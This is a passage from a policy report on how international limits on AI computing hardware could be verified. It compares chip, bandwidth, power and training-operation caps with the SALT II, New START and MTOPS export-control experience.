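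Adding memory bandwidth to a limit on chips would probably cause few new disputes over measurement, because a chip's design largely fixes its bandwidth and a laboratory can test samples. Definitions could cause more disputes. If an owner could meet the limit by switching off part of each chip's memory, its rival would ask, as Russia did about the submarine tubes, how easily someone could switch it back on. A rule that accepted only physical removal would cost the owner more but leave less to argue about.

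On this evidence, caps on the number of chips and their memory bandwidth might well produce fewer serious disputes than a single cap on training FLOP. Negotiators who still wanted the FLOP cap could borrow a rule from the Threshold Test Ban. In 1974 the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. A FLOP cap could have a similar margin, with the legal limit at 10²⁴ and formal accusations reserved for estimates above, say, 2 × 10²⁴. The margin would allow for honest disagreements about how busy the chips were, but it would also let a developer who understood the rule go somewhat over the limit without much risk.

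## What each added hardware limit would take to verify

Once inspectors have counted the chips in a data centre and noted their models, they can calculate its total memory bandwidth. They might need the owner's logs, code and data to find out how many operations a training run there used. How hard an extra limit is to verify therefore depends mostly on whether it covers something built into the chips or something the owner can change from day to day.

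The fullest survey of checking methods is *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Aaron Scher is also the first author of MIRI's draft agreement. The survey rates each method's feasibility and estimates how long it would take to design and put in place. "High" means the researchers know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some invention, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The ratings assume that governments want an agreement about as badly as the United States wanted to respond to the attacks of September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call them quick, preliminary estimates and have low confidence in most of them, so their ranking of the methods is probably more useful than the figures.

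### Number of chips

Each government would declare how many AI chips of each model it has at each site, and would report every sale or move. Inspectors would then visit sites and check a random sample of chips against the declaration. If 100 of a site's 10,000 declared chips were missing or a different model, a team that checked 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 100. New START inspectors counted the warheads on only one missile per visit, so inspectors should learn more from a visit to a data centre.

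Between visits, cameras would watch the racks, and inspectors would check what left the building, much as Americans did at the Votkinsk missile plant. Scher and Thiergart give high ratings to the register, the counting, the cameras and the exit checks. They estimate under two years for the exit checks and under a year for each of the others. Confirming a chip's identity is harder, because a state could fake an ordinary serial number. They suggest using a secret key stored inside each chip, which they think would take one to three years to make secure.

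All this covers only the chips on the list. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study from the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, examines how well outsiders could find the rest. It uses data from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owned them, but only 15% of the total to a particular facility. Governments could do better, since Epoch looked only for large facilities, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

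Satellites can help with the largest sites. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs rows of cooling towers, which look out of place beside a building of 2,000 square metres. A facility with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They admit that their cut-off rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

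Two of the proposed agreements would prohibit computing capacity above 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. Satellites could help enforce those bans. But the same two proposals would require licences for clusters starting at about 100 and 1,000 H100s, and MIRI's draft would require declarations of clusters above 16 H100s. Satellites would miss most clusters of those sizes.

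New chips are easier to track from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the leading ones, according to Scher and Thiergart. If governments did this reliably, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. That search would take about the same effort however many hardware limits the agreement had, because none of the limits could be checked on a hidden chip.

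### Processing speed and memory bandwidth

A chip's design largely fixes its speed and memory bandwidth, so the owner would declare the chip model and inspectors would look up the figures. Makers publish these figures for chips on the open market, and a laboratory can check them by testing a few samples of each model. American rules already require such tests before some exports to China. To verify an added limit on memory bandwidth, the laboratory would run a second test on the same samples.

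To verify a limit on memory bandwidth, inspectors would have to record the exact version of each chip. Nvidia has sold H100s with memory bandwidths from about 2,000 to 3,900 gigabytes a second, so inspectors who wrote down only "H100" could get the bandwidth wrong by nearly a factor of two.

Suppose a site declares 6,000 standard H100s and 4,000 H20s, and inspectors confirm both numbers. The site's total processing performance (TPP) is then about 104.5 million, its memory bandwidth is 36,100 terabytes a second, and its rated interconnect bandwidth is 9,000 terabytes a second. A treaty could cap any or all of these totals without requiring another inspection.

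A memory limit might even help with counting chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. Governments could collect shipment figures from these three companies and compare them with the number of chips that owners had declared.

Chips that a state designs for its own use would be harder to verify, because there may be no public data sheet and the state may not want a rival's engineers to test them. For new designs, Scher and Thiergart suggest that each country send a small team of experts, under strict secrecy rules, to study the design and test randomly chosen samples. They rate this as medium, at one to four years. But that estimate is for confirming that a chip's monitoring features work as agreed and have no back door, which is much harder than timing a chip on standard tasks.

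A chip that met a limit only because of a software setting would need a permanent watch instead of a single test.

### Interconnect bandwidth

A chip's rated link speed is a design specification that a laboratory can check, along with memory bandwidth. The speed at which groups of chips exchange data inside a data centre also depends on cables and switches, which the owner can replace at any time.

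Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the second of these speeds, because a limit there could separate training from ordinary use. They would divide a data centre into pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and very slow ones outside it. They based the limit on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024. If several pods trained it together in the simplest way, each pod would have to send about 810 gigabytes of proposed changes to the model every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second. A pod that only answered questions would need to take in at most about 85 kilobytes of text a second, 1.5 million times less.

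That gap overstates the protection, because researchers have found ways to train with much less traffic. Scher and Thiergart assumed that pods could exchange their changes 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, so training would need only 13 megabytes a second. Their example limit is 125 kilobytes a second, which is enough for text and would still make training about 100 times slower. The limit would also make the data centre nearly unusable, since a pod would take 75 days to load the model. The equipment would therefore need a switch that allowed occasional fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours.

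The owner would have to declare the layout of every pod, which means about 78 pods at a site with 10,000 chips and about 7,800 at a site with a million. Cameras would have to monitor the switches constantly, inspectors would visit at random, and each pod might need shielding against hidden wireless links. Pods that produce images or video might break the limit in ordinary use, so they would need separate arrangements.

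Scher and Thiergart rate the scheme as high, at under two years, because it mostly uses existing equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a computer scientist's assessment of 20 such mechanisms, is less optimistic. It puts limits built into the chips in its lowest category, "speculative", but puts limits that use outside equipment, as Scher and Thiergart's scheme does, in its second-highest, so the two assessments differ less than they seem to. Ansari also reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Llama 3.1 405B is 40 times larger, so the scheme may still work for now, but its limit would need regular revision.

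### Site power

An owner would declare each site's power supply and consumption. Electricity companies keep records, and meters are easy to read. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a site that declares 10,000 should draw about 13 megawatts, plus cooling. If the meter showed 26 megawatts, inspectors would ask what else was running. Scher and Thiergart rate this kind of check as medium, at one to two years. The check works badly when a site mixes old and new chips, or when AI chips share a building with other computers.

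Power is less useful as a limit in its own right. Each year, new chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt as the year before, so a site with a fixed power supply could do about ten times as much computation after five years. Power records also can't identify a hidden AI site by themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power around the clock, and that American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites in the United States alone.

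The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting existing hardware with power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering and report their readings remotely, so inspectors might not need to visit to read them. These devices could show how much energy chips used and how much data they exchanged, but not what the chips were computing.

### Total operations in a training run

A developer would declare the total number of operations in each large run and the figures used to calculate it. Erben and colleagues would have regulators compare the chip-based and model-based estimates, and perhaps add a third based on energy use. The first two can differ by a factor of two even when the developer reports honestly, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. That margin may be good enough for the European Union,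 which wants to know which companies have the most advanced models. Under a ban at 10²⁴ operations, the same margin could let through a run of nearly 10²⁵.

The comparison also depends on what the developer chooses to disclose, so it wouldn't catch false figures that agreed with one another. Erben and colleagues suggest getting billing and usage data from cloud companies as an independent source. This could work for a domestic regulator. In an agreement between rival states, the cloud company might answer to the same government that the inspectors were checking, or the developer might own the data centres it uses.

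For rivals, Scher and Thiergart propose "compute accounting", in which the owner shows what its chips were doing for enough of the time to rule out a forbidden run. This takes great precision at a large site. Ten thousand H100s running at full rated speed on 8-bit numbers could do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. A run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would take up 2% of that, so inspectors would have to account for the other 98%. Innocent gaps could be larger than the run they were looking for. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that an owner declares at 10²⁵ operations when the chips actually did 1.5 × 10²⁵, a difference of five times MIRI's limit.

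#### Checking what the chips did

The most thorough check is to repeat part of the work. The owner would keep a detailed record of each run, including its data and copies of the model at different stages. Inspectors would pick short segments and rerun them in a data centre that both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched. Scher and Thiergart rate the method as medium, at one to five years. Both sides would first have to be satisfied that no chip supplier had built in a back door.

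A less intrusive method is to watch the chips from outside. Training and answering questions use power and data links differently, and Ansari cites a program that recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But those systems were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the method against an owner who tries to disguise the work. Scher and Thiergart think a state could disguise it fairly cheaply. They suggest letting inspectors read the code briefly, recording how the chips behave during approved work, and then watching only for changes in the pattern. The inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with home so that they couldn't pass on what they had read.

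Work from 2026 is still limited to prototypes and first measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current that an Nvidia H200 drew during training and other work, including training hidden inside a job declared as serving users. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world. Devices on the cables would compute a short fingerprint of all the data passing through. An auditor could later request the data behind any fingerprint and have a secure facility check that the two match, which would reveal any substitution by the owner. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

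Chips could also count their own operations. According to Ansari, the H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses and link traffic, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the counters would offer little protection against a determined state. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, so inspectors would have to wait five and a half to eight years.

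All of these methods require the owner's cooperation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that they cannot cover small secret data centres, though most agreements would bring the largest data centres under monitoring.

### What each limit adds

The table starts with the number of chips and shows what each further limit would add to verification. The times come from Scher and Thiergart, except those for the three design figures. A laboratory could measure those figures today on any chip it could buy.

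| Limit | Work it adds | How often | What it exposes | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Register, factory tracking, visits, cameras, search for hidden chips | All the time | Size and location of sites | Under 2 years for visits and exit checks |
| Speed per chip | Laboratory test of samples | Once per model | Little, for chips on sale | Ready |
| Memory bandwidth | Another measurement in the same test | Once per model | Little, for chips on sale | Ready |
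| Rated link speed | Another measurement in the same test | Once per model | Little, for chips on sale | Ready |
| Traffic between pods | Special switches, more cameras and visits | All the time | Layout of the data centre | Under 2 years |
| Site power | Meter readings | All the time, but remotely | How busy the site is | 1–2 years |
| Operations in a run | Records of nearly all chip use, re-running of samples | All the time | Possibly code, data and models | 1–5 years |

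Most of the work of verifying hardware limits comes with the first one. After that, a cap on memory bandwidth adds a laboratory test for each chip model, regardless of how many chips a country has. A cap on traffic between pods adds equipment and cameras for every 128 chips.

A treaty that capped only training operations would still need most of the verification measures in the table. Inspectors would have to find the chips, count them and know how fast they were before they could tell how many operations were unaccounted for. So the agreement with the fewest numerical limits could be the hardest to verify, and caps on the number of chips and their memory bandwidth would add only a little more work.

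### What the checks give away

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why states spend so much on weapons when they could often get the same result by negotiating. Their main answer is that monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it threatens the state's security. A deal is possible only if the least monitoring that one side will accept reveals no more than the other side can tolerate. Otherwise, both sides keep arming even though they would prefer not to.

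This balance can change over time. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by domestic politics, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible.

For AI, even the first limit exposes a country, because a list of chips and sites shows a rival how strong the country is in AI and which buildings to attack or spy on. Listing the largest sites reveals less, since satellites can find most of them anyway. Declaring speed, memory bandwidth and rated link speed adds almost nothing if the chips are commercial models such as Nvidia's, because the rival can read the data sheets. It could reveal a good deal if a country relies on its own secret designs. The same memory limit might therefore reveal much more about one country than about its rival.

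Limits on traffic between pods fall in the middle. Inspectors would spend time inside the data centre but wouldn't need to see any code, data or models. Scher and Thiergart also recommend keeping AI data centres off military bases, so that inspectors don't accidentally see anything else.

How much power readings reveal depends on how often they are taken. A monthly total reveals little to a rival by itself, but combined with the number of chips, it gives a rough idea of how busy the site is. Figures that are harmless separately can therefore reveal more together, even when they come from the same visit or the same meter. Readings taken many times a second might show whether the chips were training a model, which an inspector wants to know and the owner may want to hide.

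A limit on total operations would be much harder to verify without exposing secrets. The records needed to re-run a training job include the model itself and its training data, which Scher and Thiergart think could in some futures be as sensitive as the location of a country's nuclear weapons. START I dealt with a similar problem by letting the inspected country cover its reentry vehicles. For AI, the UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests a jointly built neutral data centre, which could take in the sensitive records and report only whether the country's declaration was true. But checking that the data centre would not leak a country's best model would be much harder than inspecting a cloth cover.

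Governments that want an agreement soon could give inspectors more access to make up for some of the missing technology. Letting inspectors read the code needs hardly any new technology, but it exposes the most information. If governments wait, better hardware may let inspectors check more while seeing less. Ansari argues that such hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can detect tampering, which is roughly the standard that nuclear inspectors work to. The UN board reports that expert estimates for reaching even that standard range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to never.

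## Which limits are kept after a treaty lapses

Schelling thought rivals could keep an unsigned limit as long as each could see where the other had stopped. Washington and Moscow have come close to testing this twice. In the 1980s they kept most of the limits in SALT II, a treaty that never came into force. From 2023 they more or less kept New START's three ceilings without inspections, and since February 2026 any restraint has been voluntary. SALT II set more limits, at odder numbers, but they held for longer.

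### SALT II

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It had one overall ceiling, three smaller ceilings nested within it, and a freeze on heavy missiles. The nested ceilings mostly covered missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each hit a different target.

| What SALT II limited | Limit | United States, 1979 | Soviet Union, 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All delivery vehicles | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
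| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers for missiles with MIRVs | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers for land-based missiles with MIRVs | 820 | 550 | 608 |
| Launchers for heavy ICBMs | 308 | 0 | 308 |

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II, which it never held. Each government said it would keep to the terms if the other did. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He was opening the START talks and didn't want to spoil them. Supporters of the limits also argued that the Soviet Union had more missile production under way and could exceed them sooner than the United States could.

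The nested limits changed what both sides did. The Soviet Union built up to 818 land-based missiles with MIRVs, two short of the 820 allowed, and stopped. The United States came close to the limit of 1,200 because each new Trident submarine added 24 launchers. In 1979 it had 550 land-based missiles with MIRVs and 31 older submarines with 16 launchers each, for a total of 1,046. Six Tridents raised the total to 1,190. A seventh would have raised it to 1,214, so in 1985 the navy retired an old submarine, which brought the total to 1,198. When the eighth was ready the next year, the navy retired two more, which brought the total back to 1,190.

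The limit of 1,320 left room for 130 bombers with cruise missiles. The air force exceeded it on 28 November 1986, when it put the 131st into service.

Reagan had announced in May that he would stop following the treaty. He said that American forces should answer the Soviet threat, that the Senate had never ratified the treaty, and that it would have expired at the end of 1985 anyway. He also accused the Soviet Union of violations, mainly over a missile called the SS-25. SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and it treated a missile as new if, among other things, its throw-weight differed by more than 5% from that of an existing type. The Soviet Union had already used its allowance on another missile, so it called the SS-25 a version of the old SS-13. American officials calculated that the difference in throw-weight was far more than 5%. They also complained that Soviet engineers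 were encrypting telemetry and that the Soviet total slightly exceeded the 2,504 declared in 1979.

None of these complaints was about the MIRV limits, whose odd-looking numbers caused little trouble. The SS-25 dispute came from a technical definition of the kind Schelling had warned about.

SALT II is therefore decent evidence that a complicated set of numbers can work without legal force. Both governments had already written down limits such as 820 and 1,320 and agreed on what counted towards them, so neither had to infer them from the other's behaviour. The counting rules also suited monitoring by satellite. A launcher counted towards the MIRV limits if its type of missile had ever flown with MIRVs, whatever it held on a given day, and bombers with cruise missiles had to look different from other bombers. The treaty provided for no on-site inspections, so compliance didn't depend on them.

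The sublimits did make the treaty easier to violate. Fitting cruise missiles to the 131st B-52 exceeded a sublimit but left the total number of delivery vehicles unchanged, so it would have been allowed if the treaty had contained only the outer ceiling. But exceeding one sublimit didn't end compliance with the others. The Soviet Union said in December 1986 that it would keep observing the limits for the time being. In 1990 it declared 2,500 delivery vehicles for START I, four fewer than in 1979, and 744 land-based missiles with MIRVs. START I's counting rules were slightly different, so the near-match in totals is partly luck.

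Both sides had also chosen limits that allowed most of what they planned to build. The Soviet Union never cut its delivery vehicles to 2,250, which would have meant giving up about 250. SALT II had no ceiling on total warheads, and the Soviet Union added several thousand of them while the limits held. The limits that survived were roughly a freeze on launchers, plus a few sublimits that made the United States give up three ageing submarines.

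### New START without inspectors

Vladimir Putin suspended New START in February 2023, although the treaty had no clause that allowed a suspension. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) reports that he would return only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine and if France and Britain joined arms control talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications and stopped attending the treaty's commission, but said it would stay under the three ceilings. The United States then withheld its own data and barred Russian inspectors.

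American officials could still watch Russian forces with satellites and other intelligence. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the State Department relied on these methods, without inspections, to judge that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. The department also had "high confidence" that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. But according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START*, three consecutive annual reports said that the United States couldn't confirm Russian compliance with the warhead ceiling.

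Satellites leave much doubt about warhead numbers because Russia could load more warheads onto missiles it already has. It declared 1,549 warheads in September 2022. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that it could add about 400 to its ICBMs and 200 to 300 to its submarine missiles. That would raise its total to about 2,150 to 2,250. Intelligence agencies would probably notice the loading of hundreds of warheads, but they could easily miss a few dozen.

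That doubt became an argument against keeping the limits. Charles Richard, a retired admiral who had led US Strategic Command, told senators in February 2026 that extending the limits for a year wouldn't constrain Russia the way it would constrain the United States, partly because there would be no verification (Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing*, 2026). So the loss of inspections may have weakened support for the limits in Washington more than any warheads Russia secretly added.

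### After 5 February 2026

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but he did not offer to bring back inspections. Donald Trump called the offer a good idea, then said in January, "If it expires, it expires." He had not formally replied when the treaty lapsed, and that day he called for a better treaty instead. According to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026), negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. A Russian spokesman confirmed the discussion, but American officials did not.

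On 11 February Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told parliament that Russia would keep the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. He added that he had reason to think Washington would stay within them for the foreseeable future. This closely resembles the tacit agreement Schelling described, since Lavrov was guessing at the American limit from American behaviour.

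The guess has become harder to maintain. An American under-secretary of state had already pointed out that the United States had weapons in reserve that it could deploy. By August, a source was telling the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Moscow saw no point in offering further initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In November, Russia and its allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization formally regretted that nobody had put the Russian proposal into effect, according to Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026).

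#### What each side has deployed

As of early December 2026, neither government has announced that it has gone over any of the three ceilings. The public evidence about American submarines is conflicting. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* reported about a week after the expiry that the navy had begun putting more missiles on some of them. The timing makes this doubtful, because Congress had set aside the money to reopen the disabled tubes for work after 1 March, and the Federation of American Scientists expected the job to take several months, if not years. In October, *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), an article by a naval officer, still put the number of working tubes at 20 on each submarine, but Howard may just have repeated the treaty-era figure.

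The tubes matter because the United States declared 800 launchers and bombers in September 2022, the maximum New START allowed. If it has removed none since, reopening a single tube would bring the total to 801. As in 1986, the first limit to be exceeded could be one that few people outside the two governments had heard of.

Outside estimates can't easily replace the official figures, because they often count differently. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the United States had about 1,770 warheads deployed in February. That total is above New START's limit of 1,550, but it includes weapons stored at air bases. About 1,370 of the warheads were on long-range missiles. New START counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, so adding the 43 bombers gives roughly 1,410, well under the limit.

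The head of U.S. Strategic Command testified in March that about 2,600 warheads were meant for Russia's long-range missiles and bombers. That testimony, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026), doesn't separate warheads on missiles from those in storage, so it can't show whether Russia is under New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads.

#### What else lapsed, and what didn't

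When New START expired, the two sides also lost its ban on interfering with each other's monitoring satellites, a loss the Congressional Research Service lists among experts' worries. This is serious for an informal arrangement, which has to rely mostly on satellites for monitoring. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) quotes Michael Elliott, who represented the US military at the New START talks, as saying that intelligence estimates will likely widen into a range of possibilities and commanders will probably ask for more weapons to be safe.

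Some older, more modest arrangements survive. Kunitsyna reported in June, in *Рябков заявил о сохранении элементов стратегической стабильности с США*, that the hotlines still worked and that Russia meant to keep its agreements with the United States about missile launches and large nuclear exercises. Those agreements set no limits, so neither side gives up much by honouring them.

### Restraint or inertia

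The limits may have held partly because adding warheads is slow and expensive for both sides. The Federation of American Scientists expects that putting more warheads on American submarine missiles would take many months, because each submarine must return to port. Refilling 50 empty silos would probably take several years. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* notes that some land-based missiles would first need new parts to hold extra warheads. Elliott also thinks the Pentagon is wary of anything that competes with its replacement programmes for missiles, submarines and bombers, most of which are already late and over budget.

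Ground crews could load hundreds of nuclear weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but New START counted hardly any of those weapons. The ways of adding weapons that its ceiling did limit take months or years. Ten months without an obvious breach is therefore weak evidence that the numbers still restrain anyone.

The three years before that are better evidence, at least for Russia. Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty?*, argues that New START forced reductions only on the United States, since Russia was already under the limits when the treaty took effect in 2011. If so, Russia gave up nothing by promising to keep them. But Russia's declared total rose to 1,796 warheads in 2016, which was legal because the ceilings didn't apply until February 2018. It fell to 1,444 by that deadline and was back up to 1,549 in 2022, one below the ceiling, so the limit probably did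 constrain Russia.

Russia also could have deployed more warheads. Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, testified in 2025 that Russia's 310 ICBMs could carry up to 1,200 warheads. Gottemoeller told senators that Russia had the capacity and experience for a rapid build-up. Three years was probably enough time to load several hundred warheads, but American intelligence saw nothing on that scale. Russia most likely held back because the United States has a large reserve of its own. The Council on Foreign Relations cites an estimate that the United States could deploy another 1,900 warheads within a decade. This is Schelling's mechanism, in which each side holds back because the other could respond, though New START was still legally in force for those three years, which may have helped.

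For the United States, inertia explains more. The warhead limit hardly restrained it, since it had room for about 130 more warheads. The ceiling of 800 launchers did restrain it, and that is the limit Congress has paid to exceed.

### A pledge with one number

In *The 700 Club*, Jeffrey Lewis (2026), the founder of Arms Control Wonk, proposes keeping only one of New START's three limits. The United States, Russia and China would each pledge to have no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. Lewis chose this limit because satellites can count most of what it covers, so it would need no inspectors. By his figures, the United States had 659 and Russia 540 when they last exchanged totals, in September 2022, and China had about 492 in 2025, so none of them would have to scrap anything.

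Lewis drops the 1,550-warhead limit, although it was the best known of the three, because checking it would take inspections beyond anything China has accepted. His single number still needs counting rules, since China has many silos that may be empty and it isn't obvious whether its H-6N bomber counts. If every Chinese launcher held a missile, the total would be about 642, which leaves room for 58 more under the limit of 700. Lewis admits that the pledge wouldn't stop China from catching up in warheads, but he sees it as a way to gain time for talks.

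Lewis recalls that when START I was about to expire in 2009, the Obama administration suggested that the United States and Russia promise to stay within its limits. Russia refused, partly because foreign inspectors could come in only under a ratified treaty. That objection wouldn't apply to a pledge without inspections, but Russia may have others. Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day Sergey Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal negotiations, either with Washington alone or among the three countries (RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям*, 2026).

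### If inspectors left the data centres

A compute cap could outlast its treaty only if it covered something that outsiders could still see and a rival couldn't change quickly. A cap on training operations does badly on both counts. Outsiders can't see the operations, and a thousand H100s could pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, so a government could break the cap before its rival had decided whether it still applied.

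A limit on the number of chips would take longer to break, since a country has to buy the chips and build somewhere to put them. But a register of chips goes out of date with the first unreported delivery. A limit on memory bandwidth would weaken at about the same rate because it depends on the same register. The bandwidth of existing chips would not change after the last inspection, but nobody could be sure what chips had arrived since.

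A limit on very large sites probably has the best chance of surviving, because satellites can find them. Negotiators could include it in the same treaty as the finer limits, as a fallback, but it couldn't stop a country from filling a known building with better chips.

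## How earlier composite measures of computing power aged

From August 1991 to April 2006, American officials used a composite index called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP) to decide which computers needed an export licence. It was measured in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From 1996, other states applied it through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group that agrees on lists of sensitive goods. Unlike a compute cap, which would limit how much computing power a country may own, CTP limited how powerful a machine a company could sell. But its designers also had to rate different kinds of machines with one number, and officials then had to keep that number useful as computers got faster.

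### Working out a computer's MTOPS

*Category 4*, the computer chapter of the US export regulations as they stood around 2001, sets out the calculation in three steps. The exporter first worked out how many millions of operations each processing unit could finish in a second. The next step adjusted that speed for the length of the numbers, by multiplying it by

L = 1/3 + (bit length ÷ 96)

L is 1 for 64-bit numbers, 2/3 for 32-bit and 1/2 for 16-bit. Finally, the exporter added up the units' ratings, counting the fastest unit in full and discounting the others. If the units shared a memory, the others counted at 75% of their rating. If they had separate memories, the others counted at between 75% and 30%, with the lowest rates for the last units in very large machines. The rates were lower still if the links between units carried under 20 megabytes a second.

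Suppose a computer has four processors that share a memory, and each can do 500 million 64-bit additions a second. Ignoring its other circuits,

CTP = 500 + 0.75 × (500 + 500 + 500) = 1,625 MTOPS

Now suppose the maker changes the processors so that each can also do a billion 32-bit additions a second. At 32 bits, a processor rates 1,000 × 2/3, or 667. The rules used the higher rating, so the computer's CTP rises to 2,167, although its 64-bit arithmetic is no faster. Total processing performance (TPP), the measure in today's AI chip rules, would stay the same, because halving the bit length halves the weight TPP gives each operation.

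CTP's weights suited the machines of 1990. By the end of the decade, cheap desktop chips had extra circuits for sound and video that did many short operations at once. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says that counting these operations overstated such computers' scientific ability by up to a factor of two. CTP's allowance for slow links also became outdated. By 2001 the export regulations had a separate entry for links faster than 1.25 gigabytes a second, but CTP gave those links no more credit than links one-sixtieth as fast.

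### A limit that rose a thousandfold

In 1996 a company needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in a country such as China, India or Russia. The limit rose to 28,000 in August 2000, then to 85,000, and to 190,000 in January 2002. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, counts seven changes since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold rise over eight years. That is a doubling about every ten months. By the simplified method above, an H100 would score about 495 million MTOPS based on its 16-bit speed, about 2,600 times the final limit.

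Officials set the export limit mostly by what computers the market would soon offer. They chose 28,000 MTOPS because industry expected a 26,000-MTOPS machine to be widely available within months, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). The law required the President to tell Congress about every military use of computers up to the new limit. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had listed 172 such uses, but the President's report covered 22.

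GAO also reported in 2000 that experts in government and industry thought MTOPS was an outdated and invalid measure. It depended too heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the processor got data from memory. A group that met under the Defense Department in December 1997 had found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, but judged CTP still good enough for rating a single processor. It recommended that officials re-examine any such measure every two years.

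### Linking ordinary computers

CTP had a larger gap, because the formula didn't add together computers joined by an ordinary local network. A buyer could link 40 of the four-processor machines above, whose ratings add up to 65,000 MTOPS, and the cluster's rating would still be 1,625 MTOPS.

GAO reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from off-the-shelf parts when the licence limit was 28,000 MTOPS. Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that linking the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost. GAO's report includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, one of the countries the limit applied to. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines could not keep high performance computing from such countries.

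GAO may have overstated this. It warned that adding up the ratings of a cluster's machines didn't give the cluster's true performance, because the machines lose time passing work to one another. Livermore thought clusters did at best about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. If that applies to the 70,000-MTOPS clusters, they matched at most a purpose-built machine of about 23,000 MTOPS, which was still under the limit. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, and a 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that they weren't comparable to stand-alone machines. So the limit probably still made some work harder, though it became less useful each year.

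In *H200*, a commentary opposing strict controls on AI chips, James Lewis argues from this history that buyers will again combine weaker chips to get around the rules. His warning is fair for limits on individual products, but it applies less to a cap on a country's total computing power, because every machine in a cluster would count towards the total. Clustering would still matter for the rule that decides which chips inspectors watch. MIRI's draft adds up machines whose connections exceed 25 gigabits a second, and that figure could become as outdated as CTP's 20 megabytes.

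### Adjusted Peak Performance

The United States and Japan proposed a new formula in 2005, and the Wassenaar states accepted it unanimously. American officials switched to it in April 2006. Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) has the unit weighted teraflops (WT), where a teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second:

APP = the sum, over all processors, of W × 64-bit speed

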